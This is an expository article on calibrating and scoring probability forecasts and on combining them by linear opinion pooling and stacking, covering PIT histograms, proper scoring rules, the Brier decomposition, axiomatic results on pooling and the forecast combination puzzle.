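# Linear opinion pooling and stacking: combining probability forecasts and keeping them calibrated

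## Probability forecasts, their scores and their calibration

A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely an outcome is. Forecasters usually disagree about the same event. Three of them might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A linear opinion pool replaces the three numbers with their weighted average, which is about 0.73 if the weights are equal. Stacking chooses the weights, or a more general combining rule, by how well the combination predicts outcomes that were not used to fit the individual forecasts.

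Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, credit the linear pool to a 1961 paper by Stone. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, trace stacking to Wolpert in 1992, and most of the early work applied it to single-number predictions. Deciding whether 0.73 was a better forecast than 0.9 requires a record of forecasts and outcomes over more than one day, and some agreement on what a good record looks like.

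For a yes/no event, the forecast is a number p between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a quantity such as tomorrow's maximum temperature, the forecast is a probability distribution. Its cumulative distribution function F(x) gives the probability that the outcome is at most x. The density f is the slope of F, or probability per unit. The inverse of F gives the quantiles, so the outcome has a 90 percent chance of not exceeding the 90 percent quantile. For example, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly between 16 and 24 °C has a density of 1/8 per degree over that range, an F(22) of 0.75, and a 90 percent quantile of 23.2 °C.

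### Calibration for yes/no events

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | p) = p. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.2 on 50 days and 0.8 on another 50, and it rains on 15 of the 0.2 days and 35 of the 0.8 days. The observed frequencies are 0.3 and 0.7, so both forecasts are too extreme.

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability, so calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. This forecaster's left point is above the diagonal and the right point is below it, the usual pattern for an overconfident forecaster. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point. Here it is 0.1.

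This works well because the forecaster used only two different probabilities. Statistical models rarely issue the same probability twice, so analysts sort the forecasts into bins and compare each bin's average forecast with its event frequency. The result then depends on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew the diagram for one season of daily rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three drastically different pictures.

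Their remedy is to choose the bins from the data, with the constraint that the estimated frequency never falls as the forecast rises. An algorithm called pool-adjacent-violators merges neighbouring forecasts until this holds. For the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, it merged every forecast from 21/52 to 42/52 (40 to 81 percent) into a single bin with a rain frequency of 0.481. As far as one season of data could show, rain was about equally likely across that range of forecasts.

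ECE also depends on how the forecasts are binned, so a reported value means little without its binning scheme. If all 100 days of the example go into one bin, the average forecast and the rain frequency are both 0.5, and ECE is zero. With many bins, each bin has few cases and a noisy frequency. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this trade-off between bias and variance. Better estimators don't fully solve the problem either. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared version of ECE is consistent without some assumption about the data.

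### Calibration for quantities

A distribution for a quantity needs a different check, since the same distribution may never be forecast twice. The standard check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the value of F at the outcome. If the temperature reaches 22 °C, the PIT of the crude forecast above is 0.75. In *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), Gneiting and Resin trace this check to Dawid in 1984 and its popularity to Diebold and colleagues in 1998, who proposed plotting the values as a histogram.

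If the outcome Y follows the forecast distribution F, and F is continuous, the probability integral transform (PIT), F(Y), is uniform between 0 and 1. This is because the chance that F(Y) is at most u equals the chance that Y is at most the u-quantile of F, which is u. A forecast whose PIT is uniform is called probabilistically calibrated. Its 90 percent intervals, with endpoints at its own quantiles, contain the outcome 90 percent of the time.

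The spread of the PIT shows whether forecasts are too wide or too narrow. A uniform variable on the unit interval has mean 1/2 and mean square 1/3 (the integral of u² from 0 to 1), so its variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, or about 0.083. Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast underdispersed if its PIT variance exceeds 1/12 and overdispersed if the variance is smaller.

They illustrate this with an outcome that equals a signal plus standard normal noise. The forecaster knows the signal but may get the size of the noise wrong.

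| Forecast standard deviation (true value 1) | PIT variance | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.111 | 78% | U-shaped |
| 1 | 0.083 | 90% | flat |
| 1.25 | 0.064 | 96% | hump-shaped |

When forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in the tails, where F is near 0 or 1, so the histogram is high at its edges. Outcomes cluster near the middle when forecasts are too wide.

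The variance of the PIT values alone can mislead when forecasts are biased. If the forecast temperatures are always far too low, the PIT values cluster near 1 and have almost no variance, so the forecasts count as overdispersed even though their width may be fine. A histogram of the PIT values shows the bias, but with a small test set its shape also depends on the number of bins.

A histogram can be flat even when individual forecasts are wrong, because errors in different forecasts can cancel. Auto-calibration rules this out by requiring that, across all the occasions when the forecaster issues a particular distribution F, the outcomes follow F. Someone who sees an auto-calibrated forecast and knows nothing else has no reason to adjust it.

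Gneiting and Ranjan give a small example of the gap, with an outcome that can be 0, 1 or 2. Half the time the forecaster assigns these values probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0, while the true chances are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The other half of the time the forecaster says 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the true chances are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. Both forecasts are wrong. But one puts too little probability on the value 0 and the other too much, by the same amount, and the PIT comes out exactly uniform. (Where F jumps, as it does here, the PIT is a random point within the jump.)

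Such cancellation is impossible for yes/no events. Gneiting and Ranjan prove in their Theorem 2.12 that probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration coincide for binary outcomes. Take, for example, a forecaster who uses only a few distinct probabilities. Given a forecast p, the PIT falls at random between 0 and p if the event happens, and between p and 1 if it does not. If the event's frequency when p is forecast differs from p, the histogram has a step at p. Different forecast values put their steps in different places, so the steps cannot cancel, and the histogram is flat only if every p is right. The word "calibrated" therefore needs a qualifier for forecasts of quantities but not for forecasts of events.

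### Calibration without information

In the 100-day example it rained on half the days, so a forecaster who said 0.5 every morning would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The equivalent for quantities, which meteorologists call the climatological forecast, is to issue the long-run distribution every day, whatever the conditions.

This forecaster lacks sharpness, the concentration of the forecast itself. Gneiting and Ranjan compare two forecasters of a quantity that is normal with mean μ and variance 1, where μ changes from case to case and is itself standard normal. One knows μ and issues a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The other knows only the long-run pattern and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are auto-calibrated and have flat PIT histograms, but the uninformed forecaster's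 intervals are 41 percent wider.

Sharpness depends only on the forecast, whereas dispersion, in the PIT sense, depends on both the forecast and the outcome. A forecast can easily be sharp and wrong, so the usual aim in this literature is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty, or score, based on the outcome. The average score can reflect both how calibrated and how informative the forecasts are. The rule is proper if forecasters get their lowest expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a higher expected score.

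Some sensible-looking penalties, such as the absolute error |p − y|, are not proper because they can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. If a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7, the expected penalty for reporting p is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is smallest at p = 1, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by claiming to be certain of rain.

Three strictly proper rules recur in work on pooling:

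- The Brier score is (p − y)². A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains.
- The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The same forecast scores 0.36. For a quantity, the density at the outcome takes the place of the probability.
- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to quantities. It is the integral over all x of (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})², where the indicator 1{y ≤ x} is 1 once x reaches the outcome and 0 before. The crude temperature forecast scores 1.17 °C if the outcome is 22 °C.

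The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", integrated over every threshold x. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that the CRPS rewards probability placed close to the outcome and reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. The logarithmic score ignores closeness and penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98, near its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic score is 4.6 and would be infinite if the forecast had been 0.

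The choice of scoring rule matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Conventions also vary. Yao and colleagues flip the signs so that higher is better, and some authors sum the Brier score over both "yes" and "no", which doubles it.

### The score a forecast implies for itself

A forecast's entropy is the average score it would get if outcomes followed the forecast. For the Brier score, the entropy is p(1 − p), because the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens, which has probability p, and p² if it doesn't, which has probability 1 − p. For the CRPS, it is the integral of F(1 − F), which is 1.33 °C for the crude temperature forecast. For the logarithmic score, it is the Shannon entropy.

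Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, calls a forecast overconfident if its average score is worse than its average entropy, underconfident if it is better, and realistic if the two match. The forecaster who said 0.2 and 0.8 has an entropy of 0.16 every day and an average Brier score of 0.22 over the 100 days, and so is overconfident by 0.06.

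Being realistic is a weaker property than being calibrated. If someone forecasts rain with probability 0.5 every day in a place where it rains on 80 percent of days, their entropy and Brier score are both 0.25, so they are realistic but badly miscalibrated. Comparing the two numbers detects errors of confidence, and a forecast of 0.5 favors neither outcome.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with information, and a decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them. Group the N forecasts by their stated probability. Let group k contain n_k forecasts of p_k, with event frequency o_k, and let o be the overall frequency. Then the average Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, where

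- reliability is the average of (p_k − o_k)², weighted by n_k/N;
- resolution is the average of (o_k − o)², with the same weights;
- uncertainty is o(1 − o).

Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so low values are good, whatever the name suggests. Resolution rewards the forecaster for sorting days into groups with different frequencies. Uncertainty belongs to the weather, and no forecaster can change it. The same 100 days give the following figures for three forecasters:

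| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 or 0.7, on the same days | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster beats the perfectly calibrated one who always says 0.5, because knowing something about the weather improves the score by more than the miscalibration worsens it. Replacing 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.3 and 0.7 recovers the 0.01 lost to miscalibration without changing the resolution. The score is then 0.21, the lowest that any relabelling of the same two groups of days can achieve. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) calls this minimum the refinement score (uncertainty minus resolution) and extends the split between calibration and refinement to every proper scoring rule.

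Murphy's decomposition is exact when forecasters use a limited set of probabilities. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that it breaks down when every forecast is different, because each forecast then forms its own group, resolution and uncertainty cancel, and reliability equals the whole score. Binning the forecasts restores the groups, but the terms then add up to the score only approximately. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead recalibrate the forecasts with pool-adjacent-violators and measure miscalibration by the resulting improvement in the average score. Their three terms always add up exactly, and the method works for any proper score.

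## Forming a linear pool, and the reasons for averaging probabilities

A linear pool needs n components and a weight wᵢ for each of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The pooled probability of an event A is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

For a quantity, one can average either the distribution functions at each value x or the densities:

F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x),  f(x) = Σ wᵢfᵢ(x).

All three formulas give the same pool. F(x) is the probability of the event "the outcome is at most x", so the second formula is the first one applied to that event. The third follows because f is the slope of F, and the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes. Integrating the pooled density over any event A gives the weighted average of the components' probabilities for A, which is the first formula again.

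The pool is also the distribution of outcomes from a two-stage lottery, which picks component i with probability wᵢ and then draws the outcome from that component. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) notes that this is the formula for model averaging, where wᵢ is the probability that model i is correct. Many users don't think of their weights this way, but the interpretation explains some of the pool's odder behaviour.

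### Mean and variance

Suppose component i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The pool's mean is μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ. Its mean square is Σ wᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²), since each component's mean square is its variance plus its squared mean. Subtracting μ² gives

variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The first term is the average variance of the components. The second is the spread of their means, so the pool is wider when the means are further apart.

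An equally weighted pool of two normal forecasts with variance 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 2, has mean 1 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. Its density is almost flat between 0 and 2, so the pool is not normal. Its central 90 percent interval runs from −1.28 to 3.28, which is 39 percent wider than either forecaster's interval. If the second forecast were centred on 5, the pool would have two separate peaks and very little probability near its mean of 2.5.

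### Stone's question

The name "opinion pool" comes from Stone's 1961 paper, although Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, suggest that the idea may go back to Laplace. Stone considered a group that must choose one action and whose members agree on how good each result would be but not on the probabilities. Savage had earlier proposed choosing the action that minimizes the largest regret any member would expect, but he remarked that this rule ignores how many members hold each opinion. Stone proposed averaging the members' distributions and choosing the action with the highest expected utility under the average.

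He then asked when the pooled choice would do at least as well, under the true probabilities, as the worst of the choices that the members would have made alone. He needed extra conditions to guarantee even this, as a contrived example shows. Two advisers assign probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) to a dry, wet or frosty season. One crop pays 10 in a dry or frosty season, another pays 10 in a wet or frosty one, and a mixed planting pays 6 in a dry or wet one. The first adviser would plant the first crop and the second adviser the second, each with an expected payoff of 9. The equal-weight pool is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which favours the mixed planting, with an expected payoff of 6 against 5 for either single crop. If the true probability of frost is close to 1, either adviser's choice earns about 10 and the pool's choice earns almost nothing.

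With only two possible outcomes, the pooled choice can't have a lower expected utility than every member's choice. Each action's expected utility is a linear function of the event's probability, and the pooled probability lies between the members' lowest and highest. If the true probability is above the pooled one, the pooled choice does at least as well as that of the member with the lowest probability, and if it is below, at least as well as that of the member with the highest.

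Forecasters took up the rule within a few years. Gneiting and Ranjan describe it as the prevalent method for combining distributions and name Winkler (1968) and Zarnowitz (1969) as the pioneers.

### Pooling each event on its own

Much of the theory behind the linear pool starts from a consistency requirement called the marginalization property. Suppose several forecasters give probabilities for rain, snow and dry weather, and a road crew only needs the probability of precipitation. The crew could pool all three probabilities and then add the results for rain and snow, or it could add rain and snow for each forecaster and then pool the sums. The property, which *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) states in this event-by-event form, requires both methods to give the same probability.

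Linear pools pass this test because the order of addition doesn't matter. The geometric pool, which multiplies weighted powers of the probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one, fails it. In an example from *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), two forecasters assign probabilities of (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) to heavy rain, light rain and no rain. Pooling the three outcomes geometrically with equal weights gives "no rain" a probability of about 0.515. Combining heavy and light rain into "rain" before pooling gives "no rain" 0.5, the probability both forecasters gave it.

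McConway proved in 1981 that the marginalization property is equivalent to eventwise independence, which means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the components' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List give two practical reasons to want this independence. A panel can work through its questions one at a time, and nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding a question about hail.

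Although the requirement allows a different formula for every event, Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway showed that, with at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools satisfy it together with either of two further conditions. These are zero preservation (if every component gives an event probability zero, so does the pool) and unanimity (if all the components are identical, the pool equals them).

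To prove this for three outcomes a, b and c, let D_A be the formula for event A and p the list of the components' probabilities.

1. Let each component i put pᵢ on a, nothing on b and the rest on c. By zero preservation, b has pooled probability zero, so "a" and "a or b" have the same pooled probability. Both events have the list p, and therefore their formulas agree at p. The same argument with other pairs of outcomes shows that a single formula D serves every event.
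2. Now let each component put pᵢ on a, qᵢ on b and the rest on c. Pooled probabilities must add up, so D(p + q) = D(p) + D(q).
3. Since D is never negative, step 2 implies that it never falls when a component's probability rises. An additive function with this property is linear, so D(p) = Σ wᵢpᵢ with non-negative weights. The certain event has probability one for every component and for the pool, so the weights sum to one.

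*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* contains a similar proof for densities. It also shows that, without the further condition, the pool may include a fixed extra distribution that no component supplied, such as a uniform distribution with a 10 percent weight.

Step 2 needs a third outcome to absorb the remaining probability. With only two outcomes, a formula just has to give the event and its complement probabilities that sum to one, and many non-linear formulas do, including the median. The median of the rain forecasts 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 is 0.7, and the median for "no rain" is 0.3. With three outcomes, the medians can fail to sum to one. For example, the forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) have a median of 0.3 for each outcome, which gives a total of 0.9.

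The theorem therefore has little bearing on a single yes/no question, and how much it constrains pooling for a list of questions depends on the list. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, observe that a panel may care about a blizzard and about a rise in interest rates but not about "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates". The classic theorem assumes that the panel assigns probabilities to all such combinations, and five logically independent events generate more than four billion. Dietrich and List find that, without this assumption, the two requirements still force linearity for many lists. For others, the requirements force only the use of the same formula for every event, and that formula may be non-linear. The classic theorem applies to a forecast that gives a full distribution for a quantity, because the distribution already assigns a probability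 to every range of values.

Linearity also has a drawback, since each forecaster's weight must be the same for every event. Suppose one forecaster gives probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for rain, snow and dry weather, and another gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Someone who trusts only the first about rain and only the second about snow and dry weather gets probabilities that sum to 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4 instead of 1.

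A deeper objection is that marginalization discards information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A professor who takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously is a poor guide to Nixon's residence, so all the weight should go to the other professor. A pool that uses only the residence probabilities can't take this into account. One can choose the weights after reading the answers, but then the weights depend on the forecasts and the rule is no longer the one in the theorem.

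### Updating on news

Linear pooling generally gives different probabilities if people pool before learning new evidence than if they pool afterward. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with a horse called Sugar, who raced yesterday and is racing again today. To put numbers on their example, suppose Daniel gives probability 0.8 to Sugar having won yesterday, and Fang gives it 0.2. If she did win yesterday, Daniel puts her chance of winning today at 0.9, and Fang puts it at 0.4. The pool weights them equally, and both then learn that she won yesterday.

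- If they update first and then pool, the answer is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65.
- If they pool first, the pooled probability that she won yesterday is 0.5, and the pooled probability that she wins both races is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4)/2 = 0.40. Conditioning on yesterday's win gives 0.40/0.5 = 0.80.

By a theorem of Madansky (1964), pooling two forecasters' probabilities before updating on news gives the same result as pooling them afterward only if one forecaster has all the weight, or both agree on the probability of the news or on what follows from it. Dietrich and List point out that when the results differ, someone who controls when the news comes out can influence the group's pooled opinion.

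One reply is that the weights ought to change. Daniel expected yesterday's win and Fang did not, so Daniel now has the better record. Raiffa showed in 1968 that conditioning the pool makes each forecaster's new weight proportional to the old weight times the probability they gave to what happened. Daniel's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If the weights are probabilities that each forecaster is right, as in model averaging, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The reply is weaker when the weights are a convention, such as equal shares for every member of a committee, because the committee then has to decide whether to keep them fixed or update them.

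A geometric pool solves this problem, since it gives the same answer whether pooling or updating comes first, but it brings back the failure of marginalization. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* proves that only a rule that copies one fixed forecaster has both properties. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, thought this conflict mattered less than it seems to, because a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and need not behave like one. That argument is reasonable for a published summary of expert opinion, but it helps less when someone plans to act on the pool and keep updating it.

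### Losing agreement about independence

Linear pools can also make events dependent when every forecaster considers them independent. Suppose two forecasters both treat rain in Oslo and rain in Sydney as independent. One gives each city a probability of 0.9, so rain in both has probability 0.81. The other gives each city 0.1, so rain in both has probability 0.01. With equal weights, the pool gives each city 0.5 and rain in both 0.41, but independence would require 0.25. Under the pool, the probability of rain in Sydney is 0.5, but it rises to 0.82 given rain in Oslo.

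For two forecasters with weights w and 1 − w, the excess is w(1 − w) times the product of their differences in probability for the two events, here 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. It is zero only if one forecaster has all the weight or they agree about at least one of the events. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to Laddaga and to Lehrer and Wagner. The excess has the same cause as the extra variance in pools of quantities. When it rains in Oslo, the forecaster who expects rain everywhere looks more credible, and the pool shifts toward that forecaster's view of Sydney.

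Elkin and Pettigrew consider this failure more serious than the one about updating. Dietrich and List are less concerned, partly because a much larger class of rules has the same problem, including every geometric pool that doesn't simply copy one forecaster, as Genest and Wagner showed in 1987. Dietrich and List also doubt that a pool should preserve every shared judgement of independence. Some of these judgements are numerical coincidences, and only those that reflect how the events are causally connected seem worth preserving. The Oslo and Sydney example is still a failure by that standard. A user who needs joint probabilities for unrelated events would do better to pool the forecasts for each event separately and then multiply the results.

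### The pool's score

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification, as a fair representation of opinions, but not an epistemic one. There is, however, an argument from accuracy that doesn't rely on their axioms. Take an event with component probabilities pᵢ and pooled probability p̄ = Σ wᵢpᵢ. For any number h,

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − h)² = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)² + (p̄ − h)².

This follows from writing pᵢ − h as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − h) and expanding the square. The cross term, 2(p̄ − h) Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄), is zero because p̄ is the weighted average of the pᵢ. The first term on the right is the disagreement D, which doesn't depend on h.

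Two results follow. If h is a candidate for the combined forecast, the left side is its average squared distance from the components, which is smallest at h = p̄. The linear pool is therefore the most central choice. If instead h is the outcome y, the left side is the components' average Brier score, and rearranging gives

pool's score = average component score − D.

For the rain forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 with equal weights, D is 0.016. If it rains, the average Brier score is 0.087 and the pool scores 0.071. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.553 and 0.538. The pool's improvement over the average score is the same either way, so one can calculate it before the outcome is known.

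The identity extends to the CRPS because it holds for the Brier score at every threshold x. Krüger proves both results for all kernel scores, a family of proper scoring rules built from a measure of distance between outcomes, though his proof that the pool is most central assumes a finite number of possible outcomes. The family includes the Brier score, the CRPS, squared error and versions for several quantities at once. For all kernel scores, D is also the sum, over pairs of components, of wᵢwⱼ times the divergence between the two. Divergence is the expected loss from issuing one distribution when the other is true, which for the Brier score is the squared difference between the probabilities. For a given average component score, the pool therefore does better the more its components differ. D also measures how underconfident a pool of well-calibrated components becomes.

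Under the logarithmic score, which is not a kernel score, the pool still does at least as well as the average component, but the gain depends on the outcome. For the three rain forecasts, the gain is 0.014 if it rains and 0.153 if it doesn't. The second gain is larger mostly because the pool softens the heavy penalty on the forecast of 0.9. The claim that the pool is the most central forecast is also weaker. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* shows that the linear pool is most central if one measures the expected loss from using the pool when a component is true. If one instead measures the expected loss from using a component when the pool is true, the geometric pool is most central.

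Beating the average component is not the same as beating the best one. The two normal forecasts centred on 0 and 2 have a D of 0.24 under the CRPS, and their scores are:

| Outcome | Forecast centred on 0 | Forecast centred on 2 | Average | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The pool beats both forecasters when the outcome falls roughly midway between their centres, from about 0.64 to 1.36. If the outcome lands on one of the centres, the forecaster who chose it does far better than the pool. A yes/no outcome is either 0 or 1 and never falls between the forecasts, so on any single occasion when the components differ, at least one has a better Brier score than the pool. The pool can beat every component only over many occasions, when different components do best at different times.

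The pool beats its best component over a set of occasions only if D, averaged over those occasions, exceeds the gap between the components' average score and the best component's score. Suppose one forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.10 and another 0.30. An equal-weight pool beats the better forecaster only if D averages more than 0.10, which requires the root-mean-square difference between their probabilities to exceed 0.63. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) likewise warn in their review, *Forecast combinations*, that adding inaccurate forecasts can make a simple average worse.

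### A Bayesian reading

A Bayesian would treat the experts' stated probabilities as data and use them to update her own probability p for the event, rather than start by averaging them. To do this, she needs the joint distribution of the experts' statements given that the event happens, and another given that it does not. These distributions are rarely available.

Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, asked what she can do with less. They found that if she specifies only the mean of the experts' probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, and requires her updating formula to satisfy a certain consistency condition, Bayes' theorem leads to

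λ₀p + λ₁q₁ + … + λₙqₙ.

This is a linear pool in which her own prior is one of the components. Before she hears the experts, the expected value of her updated probability must equal her prior, p. If her expected value for each expert's report is also p, the coefficients must sum to one.

The result gives the linear pool a Bayesian basis when the decision maker knows little about the experts, but it doesn't make fixed weights right in general. Suppose two experts start from her prior and each knows everything she knows and more. If one of them has learned that the event won't happen and gives it probability 0, her probability should also be 0, whatever the other expert says. But if the other expert's forecast is above 0 and has positive weight, the pool gives a positive probability.

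Genest and Schervish also derive a product formula for experts whose reports are independent given the outcome. Its result differs greatly from a linear pool's when experts agree for separate reasons, as in Dietrich and List's example of a climate panel whose members all say 0.9 based on different private evidence. With two such experts and a shared prior of 0.5, each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 9, so together they raise the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. A linear pool of the two experts and the prior cannot exceed 0.9.

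## Setting weights without a full fit

People often have to choose a pool's weights before they know much about the components. A panel of experts may meet only once, and a new model's forecasts may overlap with those of older models for just a few months. The simplest option is to give each of n components a weight of 1/n. Clemen and Winkler (1986) note that this requires no information about how precise the forecasts are or how they depend on each other. But equal weighting treats the forecasters as exchangeable, as if swapping any two would change nothing.

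### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights are hard to beat. Wang and colleagues cite the first M-competition, a 1982 contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 time series, in which the simple average outperformed the individual methods. In the later M4 competition, an equal-weight average came third on the yearly series. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. It is a puzzle because the best possible weights can't do worse than equal weights, which are one of the available choices.

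The usual explanation starts from a formula by Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, who combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Suppose two unbiased point forecasts have errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first forecast has weight w, the error variance of the combination is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

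Setting the slope to zero gives the optimal weight:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

For standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, w* is 0.84/1.24, or about 0.68. The error variance is then 0.871, against 0.910 for equal weights and 1 for the better forecast alone. Equal weights therefore achieve most of the reduction, and the optimal weights lower the variance by only another 0.039.

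That gain requires knowing w*, which forecasters in practice estimate from past errors. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that if the estimate is independent of the current forecasts, using it adds to V the variance of the estimate times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. In the example, the difference has variance 1.24, so an estimate centred on w* beats equal weights only if its standard error is below 0.177. An estimate that uses the same data as the forecasts may also be correlated with them, which can bias the combination even if both forecasts are unbiased.

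With m forecasts and T past outcomes, estimating the weights by least squares raises the expected squared error by a fraction (m − 1)/T, even under favourable assumptions (Elliott and Liao, 2025, *Combining Forecasts*). The error variance under equal weights is 4.5 percent above the optimum here, so estimated weights beat equal weights only with more than about 22 past outcomes, which many quarterly forecasters don't have.

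The same algebra covers yes/no events, because the Brier score is a squared error. Each forecast's average Brier score replaces its variance, and the average product of the two forecasts' errors replaces ρσ₁σ₂.

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the potential gains from unequal weights are usually small. Elliott and Liao checked this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasts, using 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. Averaging beat estimated weights out of sample in about half of the groups. The forecasters had similar error variances and positively correlated errors, so unequal weights could improve little on the average. When Elliott and Liao drew random correlation matrices with these features for seven forecasters, the expected loss from estimating the weights exceeded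 the potential gain in nearly all draws with 100 past outcomes, and in 90 percent of draws with 200.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) mentions another explanation, structural breaks, after which weights that suited the old data no longer suit the new. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual tests are too weak to detect a real advantage over equal weights. In one of their simulations the best weight was 0.25, yet with fewer than 1,000 observations a test of equal weights against estimated ones found a difference less than half the time. This held for point forecasts under squared error and for linear pools of distributions under the logarithmic score. Failure to reject equal weights is therefore weak evidence that they are best.

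### When equal weights are optimal

Krüger extends the analysis from point forecasts to every kernel score, including the Brier score and the CRPS. Let Sᵢ be the expected score of component i and dᵢⱼ the expected divergence between components i and j. By the identity for the pool's score, a pool with fixed weights has an expected score of

Σ wᵢSᵢ − Σ wᵢwⱼdᵢⱼ,

where the second sum runs over pairs. For two components, this is lowest at w₁ = 1/2 + (S₂ − S₁)/(2d₁₂), or at the nearest end of the range if that value falls outside 0 to 1. With scores of 1 and 1.44 and a divergence of 1.24, the formula returns Bates and Granger's 0.68. The weight moves away from one half when one component is better, but it moves less if the two disagree a lot.

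Krüger proves that equal weights are optimal when all components have the same expected score and all pairs have the same expected divergence. When the expected scores are equal, the weights don't affect the average component score, so the best pool is the one with the most expected disagreement. If every pair has expected divergence d, that disagreement is d(1 − Σ wᵢ²)/2, which is largest when the weights are equal.

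Equal accuracy alone does not justify equal weights. If three forecasters are equally accurate but two of them always issue identical forecasts, the best pool gives the third a weight of 1/2 and splits the rest between the other two, because equal weights would count the duplicated forecast twice.

For unbiased point forecasts under squared error, the two conditions mean that the errors have equal variances and equal pairwise correlations. The CRPS also depends on the shape of the forecast distributions, so forecasters with equally accurate means but distributions of different widths would typically violate the conditions.

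Krüger simulated what happens as the first condition fails. The outcome is the sum of three signals and some noise, and each forecaster sees one signal and issues the correct distribution given that signal. The average CRPS was as follows:

| Forecast | Equally good forecasters | Third about 12% better | Third about 30% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third forecaster alone | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Equal weights | 0.96 | 0.98–0.99 | 1.09 |
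| Weights fitted to 16 outcomes | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Weights fitted to 125 outcomes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

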